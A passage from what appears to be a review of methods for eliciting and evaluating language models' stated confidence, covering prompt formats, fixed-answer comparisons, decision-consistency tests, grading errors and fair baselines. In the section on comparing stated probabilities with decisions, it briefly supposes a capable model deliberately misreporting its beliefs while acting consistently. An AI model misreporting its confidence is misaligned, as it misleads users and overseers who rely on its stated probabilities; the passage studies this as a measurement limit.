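$$s=\tfrac12\bigl[(p_S-p_0)+(p_0-p_W)\bigr]=\tfrac12(p_S-p_W)$$

One prompt asked for a single probability. The other asked for five weighted estimates of the same probability, which a program then averaged using the weights. The second prompt was meant to avoid extreme replies (at most 5% or at least 95%), because a model that starts at 100% can't go any higher when it sees supporting evidence. The table shows results for the three main models.

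| Model | Movement, one estimate (points) | Movement, five estimates (points) | Extreme replies, one estimate | Extreme replies, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 18.6 | 10.7 | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20.0 | 6.3 | 42.0% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 22.8 | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Averaging five estimates instead of asking for one reduced extreme replies in all 15 model set-ups, but usually also made the model less responsive to evidence. Responsiveness fell sharply in the two small models and slightly in GPT-6.1 Sol. The small models also moved their probabilities in the wrong direction more often. After a sentence that strengthened the evidence, Qwen3's probability fell in 34% of cases, up from 14% with a single estimate. Some of these reversals may be noise, because two single replies are often the same round number, while two averages almost never match exactly.

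Averaging causes part of the lost movement. For Qwen3, the weighted average moved 7.9 points less than the single estimate, but the estimate with the highest weight moved only 4.6 points less. An unweighted average moved 10.3 points less. The same order held in 14 of the 15 set-ups, so the weights seem to be informative. However, the comparison was not planned in advance, and for OLMo 2 the highest-weighted estimate was no better than the average.

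These experiments can't show which prompt gives better probabilities. The labelers recorded only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability, not by how much, so a smaller change might be too cautious or a sensible correction to an overreaction.

The wording of the evidence mattered too. Changing "Here is something else you learned" to "Someone said that" reduced the average movement by 2.0 points for Qwen3, 4.8 for OLMo 2 and 5.4 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but caution doesn't fully explain the reduction, because all three models also moved in the wrong direction more often. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share of wrong moves rose from 9.2% to 11.7%.

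### Asking about points singly or together

Some forecasts concern a whole curve, such as how a battery's performance changes with its design. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave models a few points from an unknown curve and asked for its value elsewhere. Many curves fit two known points, and a good forecaster should be less certain where those curves differ most.

They compared two ways of asking. In pointwise querying, each request asks for one value, so no prediction can influence another. In joint querying, one reply lists all the values. If $D$ stands for the known points and $y_j$ for the value at place $x_j$, the probabilities of a full set of predictions are

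$$P_{\text{pointwise}}=\prod_j P(y_j\mid x_j,D),\qquad P_{\text{joint}}=\prod_j P(y_j\mid y_1,\dots,y_{j-1},\mathbf{x},D)$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the full list of places. In a joint reply, the model can fit each value to the ones it has already written. This made the curves more coherent, but they followed the known points less faithfully, probably because an early error carried over into later values.

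Lei and Cooper also added a warning that the data did not determine a unique curve. With pointwise querying, this made the predictions vary more across repeated runs. Any warning might have this effect, just as irrelevant opening text changed stated confidence in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. Lei and Cooper therefore included a control prompt with an unrelated warning. With that control prompt, predictions stayed close to those from the neutral prompt, so the effect came from the content of the relevant warning.

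A wider spread of predictions is useful only if it appears where the known points leave the curve ambiguous. To measure this ambiguity, Lei and Cooper generated many curves that fit the known points and measured how much they differed at each place. They then calculated its rank correlation with the spread of the model's predictions. With neutral prompts, the correlation was often weak or even negative. The relevant warning improved it with pointwise querying but had much less effect with joint querying. Asking about each point separately is therefore a better way to find where a model's predictions are unreliable, though it takes more requests.

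The order of the evidence also matters. As the models received more data points, their token confidence fell and then recovered, and it reached its lowest level earlier when the most informative data points came first. A standard statistical method ends with the same uncertainty whatever the order of the data, but the models could end up with different results. None of these experiments had the models state their confidence or write out their reasoning, so models that think before they answer may behave differently.

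### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

People often want a probability so they can act on it. If a model recommends a treatment and says there is a 30% risk of disease, they would want to know whether the recommendation reflects that 30%. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test for this that requires no access to the model's internals and no assumption about how it values different outcomes.

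The model sees a description of a patient and gives the probability that the patient has a particular condition. In a separate conversation, it sees the same description and chooses to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. This prevents the stated number from influencing the choice. The experimenters know whether each patient has the condition, but the model doesn't.

If the stated probability contains everything the model uses to judge the patient's condition, the choice should reveal nothing more about that condition:

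$$a\perp\theta\mid p$$

Here $a$ is the action, $\theta$ is the patient's true condition and $p$ is the stated probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% risk, and 30 of them are ill. It diagnoses the condition in 40 of them, 20 of whom are ill, and rules it out in the other 60, 10 of whom are ill. The 30% is perfectly calibrated, but 50% of the diagnosed patients are ill, compared with 17% of the others. The model's choices must therefore reflect information missing from its stated probability. A preference for caution could change how many patients it diagnoses, but it couldn't make those patients more likely to be ill than the rest.

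A model that chose at random and stated random probabilities would pass this test, so Yamin and colleagues added another condition. As the stated probability rises, choices should shift towards actions that are worth more if the patient is ill. For any two stated probabilities $p<p'$,

$$\sum_a q_a(p)\,d_a\;\le\;\sum_a q_a(p')\,d_a$$

where $q_a(p)$ is the share of cases in which the model chooses action $a$, and $d_a$ is how much more that action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. Since nobody knows the model's values, a program looks for any set of $d_a$ that satisfies the condition.

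The study tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning) on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test, so the models' choices contained some information missing from their stated probabilities. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't fix this.

The amount of missing information was often small. Yamin and colleagues measured it by training a program to predict the patient's condition from the stated probability, then adding the model's choice as an input. Adding the choice reduced the squared prediction error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 15.2% for Llama. Most models also met the second condition at least weakly. The one clear violation was Llama on fever, where a higher stated risk did not consistently go with choices suited to a higher risk.

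A mismatch between a model's stated probability and its choices shows that the probability doesn't fully capture what drives those choices, so someone who knows only the probability can't fully explain or predict them. It doesn't show that the model is hiding its real belief. A model might round both 27% and 33% to 30% while its choices still reflect the difference, and random variation between the two conversations could also cause a mismatch. The stated probability can be accurate despite a mismatch, as the example of the 100 patients shows.

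Passing both tests would be only weak evidence that the model believes the probability it states. Yamin and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, the choices of a model that passes would look just like those of a roughly rational agent who held the stated belief. But a capable model that deliberately misreported its beliefs could make the same choices.

A model can also act in line with its stated probabilities even if they contradict one another. If it gives a patient a 50% chance of high blood pressure, and puts the risk of heart disease at 30% with high blood pressure and 10% without it, its overall estimate of the risk should be 20%. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the component probabilities and the overall probability separately. The two usually disagreed by much more than they did for a simple statistical model. Models that did well on the decision tests did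 not necessarily do well on this one.

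## What a fair comparison of prompts must hold fixed

A new prompt rarely changes only the stated confidence. It can also change the answers, the share of them that are right, and the number of replies with a readable rating. Chain of thought, for example, lowered GPT-4's ECE on school mathematics because more of its answers were right. A prompt with a strict format could also lower ECE by causing wrong answers to be left out of the score. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and always states 90%, which gives an ECE of 0.30. If the scoring program drops 20 of the 40 wrong answers because it can't read them, then 60 of the remaining 80 are right and the ECE falls to 0.15, even though the model still states 90% every time.

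Even small changes in wording alter answers. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models ten versions of the same instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". Only 64% of the versions, counting the default, produced an answer with the same meaning as the default's on the obscure questions of PopQA, compared with 88% on TriviaQA. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences.

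### The fixed-answer comparison

A fixed-answer comparison removes this problem. The experimenter collects one answer to each question, grades it once, and measures confidence in that answer in several ways. Accuracy stays the same, so any difference in the scores comes from the confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* used this design, presenting the same answer sometimes as the model's and sometimes as the user's.

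The design can also show how much of a new prompt's benefit comes from better answers. Let $S(a,r)$ be the Brier score when the answers come from prompt $a$ and the ratings from prompt $r$. For an old prompt A and a new prompt B,

$$S(B,B)-S(A,A)=\bigl[S(A,B)-S(A,A)\bigr]+\bigl[S(B,B)-S(A,B)\bigr]$$

The left bracket changes only the ratings, and the right bracket changes only the answers. Suppose prompt A gets 60% of answers right at a constant 90% confidence, for a Brier score of 0.33, and prompt B gets 70% right at a constant 80%, for a score of 0.22. If B's confidence question produces 80% when applied to A's answers, they score 0.28. Lower confidence then accounts for 0.05 of the improvement and better answers for 0.06. Changing the answers first gives an intermediate score of 0.25, which attributes 0.08 to the answers and 0.03 to the confidence. Because the split depends on the order,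 it is safest to report all four scores.

Some protocols are meant to change the answer, and a fixed-answer comparison excludes by design any benefit from that change, such as when writing down St. Louis and Chicago side by side leads a model to give up Chicago. Fixing the answer may also alter the protocol itself. In a top-k prompt, the confidence depends on the candidates the model has just written, and inserting an answer from elsewhere changes that text. A fixed-answer comparison shows which way of asking gives better confidence in a given set of answers. Determining which prompt serves users better also requires comparing the complete prompts, each with its own answers.

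### One answer scored in three contexts

Kim and Kang compared models' stated confidence with their token confidence, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens. They tested five open models with seven to nine billion parameters on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four MMLU subjects, which makes 20 model-dataset combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. They used a prompt from Tian and colleagues to ask each model for a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They then kept the guess, its grade and the stated probability fixed, and changed only the text before the guess when they computed its token confidence.

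In the bare context, the user's message contained the question and the word "Answer:". Another context moved "Answer:" to the start of the model's reply. The last context was the original confidence prompt, with the guess placed where the model had written it. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations.

| Confidence in the same answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.433 | 0.702 |
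| Token, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token, "Answer:" in the reply | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token, confidence prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token confidence does in the bare context, but worse under the confidence prompt. Someone who tried only one context would reach a firm conclusion about which measure is better, and that conclusion would depend on the context they tried.

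The average ECEs look almost identical, but there were large changes within the combinations. In the bare context, the ECEs of stated and token confidence differed by 0.304 on average. Switching to the confidence prompt changed this gap by 0.287, nearly as much as the gap itself. The better method changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the 95% intervals excluded zero in both contexts. There were also 8 such reversals in AUROC.

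Accuracy largely explains the reversals in ECE. Average token confidence was 15% in the bare context and 73% under the confidence prompt. The lower figure is closer for a model that is right 30% of the time, and the higher one for a model that is right 70% of the time. Token confidence was better calibrated under the confidence prompt in 8 of 10 combinations with accuracy above 50%, and in none with accuracy below 50%. The rise in AUROC needs another explanation, because raising confidence without reordering the answers can't affect it. The context must have changed how the answers rank by confidence.

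Most of the shift came from the instructions rather than the position of the answer. With "Answer:" in the reply, stated confidence led by 0.153 in AUROC. When an instruction to give a short guess was added, with no mention of confidence, stated confidence trailed by 0.019. Describing a baseline only as "a prompt without a confidence request" is therefore too vague.

The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with 14 to 72 billion parameters. It was much smaller when models chose among lettered options, where the method with the better AUROC never changed. Published work follows no single convention. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 studies and found the context clearly stated for 11 of the methods. Six of those used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and five used one that did.

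### Answers supplied by the experimenter

The stated number never changed in those tests. To see what affects it, Kim and Kang wrote an answer they chose after "Guess:" and let the model fill in only the probability. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted forms of each answer, the model gave the standard form 11 points more confidence than the first alternative, although both were correct.

The same test showed that stated confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones. The correct answer received only 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model. The two received equal confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong one received more in 22%. When Kim and Kang replaced the standard form with the alternative one on TriviaQA, the wrong answers received 1.9 points more than the correct ones. The models did give low confidence to absurd answers, with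 an average of 18% for answers that belonged to a different question.

On questions a model had got wrong, its own wrong answer scored 4.4 points higher than another model's wrong answer, and about the same as the correct one. The prompt didn't say whose answer it was, so a label can't explain the preference. Fixed-answer tests of prompts are best run on the model's own answers in its own wording, because a threshold fitted to them may not suit answers from elsewhere.

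Kim and Kang turned their findings into a checklist for comparing stated confidence with token confidence. The table lists a reason for each item, usually the size of the effect they measured.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer | Under the confidence prompt, token confidence was 0.187 higher for the answer generated there than for the same model's answer to another prompt |
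| Which answer the scores describe | Scoring the benchmark's answer instead of the model's lowered token confidence by 0.458 under the confidence prompt |
| Full text before the answer | It moved the ECE gap by 0.287 |
| How token probabilities are combined | It moved the ECE gap by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Grading rule and answer format | Exact matching moved the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context |
| A ranking score beside ECE | The verdict from ECE depends on accuracy |
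| ECE method and bins | They moved the gap by 0.027 or less |
| Paired intervals | Five of 13 apparent reversals in AUROC were too uncertain to count |
| Source and exact wording of supplied answers | Wording alone moved stated confidence by 0.114 |

### Rewording the confidence question

If two wordings of the same request give different ratings, a comparison that uses one wording of each prompt may mistake the wording's effect for the structure's. Xia and colleagues measured this with a robustness score:

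$$R=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{SD}\bigl(\{c_{i,m}\}_{m\in I_i}\bigr)$$

Here $c_{i,m}$ is the confidence for question $i$ under wording $m$, SD is the standard deviation, and $I_i$ is the set of wordings that led to the same answer as the default wording. When only the instruction for answering varied, stated confidence scored 0.986, so ratings of the same answer had an average standard deviation of 1.4 points. When the confidence request varied, the score was 0.913, which corresponds to an average standard deviation of 8.7 points.

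The seven confidence requests asked for different things. Some changed the scale, some replaced "probability" with "certainty" or "confidence", and two asked for a phrase from a list whose highest value was 0.95. That limit alone would give a model that always chose the top of the scale a standard deviation of about 2 points across the seven requests. Ratings from the numerical prompts also correlated more closely with one another than with ratings from the phrase lists. Paraphrases that keep the scale may matter less. In a check on 100 questions, *Look It Up* (2025) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between ratings from two similar wordings for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. But correlation does not measure constant shifts, so it would still be 1 if one wording added ten points to every rating.

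High robustness can also be a bad sign, since a model that always outputs 95% confidence scores a perfect 1. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, stated confidence differed by only about 3 to 8 points more between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers.

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, measured how rewording a confidence request changes decisions based on the rating. The study is small, with 99 TriviaQA questions for each of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model was asked in a separate request to rate its confidence in its finished answer. It was then asked again with a paraphrase, and once more for the probability that the answer was wrong. Ratings moved by 4 to 8 points on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A program that withheld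 answers below that threshold would show or withhold those answers depending only on the wording.

Some of Claude's changes may be random, because its service did not accept a temperature setting and nobody repeated the original wording as a control. DeepSeek ran at temperature 0, so chance is a less likely explanation for its changes. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944 and lowered Claude's from 0.959 to 0.927, but these effects on ranking are harder to interpret because DeepSeek made only nine errors and Claude eight. Moving a single wrong answer from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change AUROC by at least 0.11.

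### Shared mistakes among samples

Meyer and colleagues also asked each question three more times and used the share of matching replies as a confidence score. This score had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Claude, compared with 0.956 and 0.937 for the confidence each model gave with its answer. All three extra replies repeated the mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight.

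*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent when 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong default reply. According to *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), detectors that rely on consistency did worse than chance on these errors. A wrong answer that appears in every reply has the highest possible consistency score, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and the AUROC for separating these errors from right answers can't exceed 0.5.

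More samples and different wordings don't necessarily stop a model from repeating a wrong answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong for everyone who tried them, usually two or three people per question. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1 mini's error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Five replies to one question therefore count for much less than five independent observations, both as evidence for the answer and in the statistics of an experiment.

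### Grading errors

Any score for confidence depends on the answers being graded correctly. Meyer and colleagues graded answers with a program that compared them with a list of accepted ones, then checked by hand every answer the program had marked wrong. The program had rejected "Hazell" because the list had "James Hazell". It had also rejected a model's correct answer that the tennis player Jimmy Connors won eight Grand Slam titles, because the list had ten. The corrections raised measured accuracy by four points for DeepSeek and three for Claude. After one disputed question was also removed, nine of DeepSeek's original 14 errors remained.

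A few grading errors can dominate a confidence score. A right answer given at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total Brier penalty, but 0.9025 if the grader marks it wrong. Four such errors in 100 answers raise the Brier score by 0.036, almost as much as DeepSeek's whole score of 0.042 after the corrections. Nobody checked for wrong answers that the program had accepted, so the corrections could only raise measured accuracy.

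A grading rule can also favor one method. When Kim and Kang switched to exact matching on the datasets where this was practical, accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. In the bare context, stated confidence was above accuracy and token confidence was usually below it, so stricter grading made stated confidence look worse and token confidence look better, although neither had changed.

Structured prompts add a further risk because they change how much a model writes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that many automatic graders and many uncertainty measures depend on the length of the reply, which can systematically raise or lower scores. It helps to extract the final answer and give only that to a grader who doesn't know which prompt produced it. Some disagreement will remain, since even when Xia and colleagues checked 200 judgments, two people agreed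 only 93% of the time on whether an answer was correct.

### A worked design

The protocol in the Olympics example asks for two candidate answers, probabilities that total 100, a reason for doubt and a revision. A fair test of a protocol like this needs four other prompts. The wording here is invented.

| Prompt | Added to the question | What the comparison reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No request | Nothing about uncertainty | Whether asking about confidence costs accuracy |
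| Free-form request | Hedge your answer if you are unsure. | Whether structure beats a loose request |
| Bare numeric request | Give your answer and your confidence from 0 to 100. | Whether the extra steps beat asking for a number |
| Placebo | Name two colors. Give each a percentage, and give one to "any other color", so that the total is 100. Write down one reason to dislike the first. Revise the percentages if necessary. Then give your answer and your confidence from 0 to 100. | Whether the content of the steps matters, or only their length and form |

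A structured prompt is worth comparing with three baselines: a prompt with no confidence request, a free-form request, and a bare numeric request. The first is needed because asking for confidence may affect accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that dropping the request left accuracy unchanged, but their replies contained only an option letter and a number, and a longer protocol could easily affect accuracy. The free-form request is what most users would otherwise try. Its hedges must be assigned numerical values, which should come from separate questions, and AUROC is the safer score because it depends less on those values. The bare numeric request makes the results comparable with earlier papers. Leaving out any of these baselines can change the conclusion. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) found that the choice of baseline affected whether a model's check of its own answer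 seemed to help.

A fair comparison needs a placebo prompt because extra text can have effects of its own, as the irrelevant opening sentences in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues showed. Lei and Cooper used an unrelated warning as a placebo. In *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) required a method for repairing faulty programs to beat both an untreated baseline and a placebo of the same form. With four attempts each, small code models solved 10 of 40 hard tasks when they saw information about their errors and 12 when they saw the placebo. A structured prompt for eliciting uncertainty should also have to beat both, because a distracting placebo could worsen the model's confidence estimates and make the structured prompt look better than it is. The placebo must not ask the model to check its work, since that can itself change the results. In *AfriSyCo* (2026), an instruction to verify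 independently almost doubled the extra effect of an assertive claim in the prompt, from 20.5 to 40.2 percentage points.

Each prompt should be tested in perhaps five wordings, and the report should give the average and the spread. Trying many wordings of the structured prompt and keeping the best is unfair to the baselines. If wordings differ in AUROC with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of ten will be about 0.03 above their average by luck alone. Someone also has to check that the wordings mean the same thing, which is hard. In *Which Prompting Technique Should I Use?* (2025), pairs of researchers reviewed ten versions of each technique, and their agreement was only moderate (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

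**Equal numbers of calls.** If the protocol uses five calls per question, the bare numeric request should also get five, with its ratings averaged. Otherwise the test may only show that five ratings are better than one. In İşcan's project, an apparent gain of six percentage points vanished once both sides had the same number of attempts. Calls can differ greatly in length, so the report should also state how much text each prompt produced.

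A fair comparison tests every prompt on the same questions and models. *ReasonLab* (2026), a comparison of eight prompting techniques, bases its main results on the combinations that all the techniques share, since this allows paired tests. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole questions, keeping all the wordings and repeated calls for a question together, because their errors are correlated. The comparison also needs enough questions to give a narrow interval. When Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement, the 95% interval for the change in DeepSeek's Brier score ran from −0.021 to 0.016. Interval width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so narrowing the interval to ±0.01 would take about 340 questions for DeepSeek and about 620 for Claude.

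The experimenter should also run a fixed-answer test, in which each confidence procedure rates the answers from the bare numeric request, as far as its format allows. This separates improvements in the ratings from improvements in the answers. As in the format test by Ghosh and colleagues, the experimenter should decide in advance on the main score and the size of difference that counts as a success.

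**Refusals and unparsed replies.** The share of usable replies is itself a result. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), 331 of 1,260 follow-ups produced "N/A" when the model was asked for a percentage but a confidence category when it was asked for a category. When Kim and Kang switched to a 0–100 scale and kept only replies with the label "Probability:", they lost 74% of Llama 3 8B's replies and almost none from the other models. The replies that remain may also be unrepresentative. Ding could read a stated confidence in only 39 of 50 cases on GPQA, and warns that those 39 were a favorable subset. A comparison should therefore count refusals and unreadable replies separately for each prompt, then score the prompts twice, once on the questions where all of them produced a usable rating and once on all questions, with a penalty for missing ratings set before the experiment.
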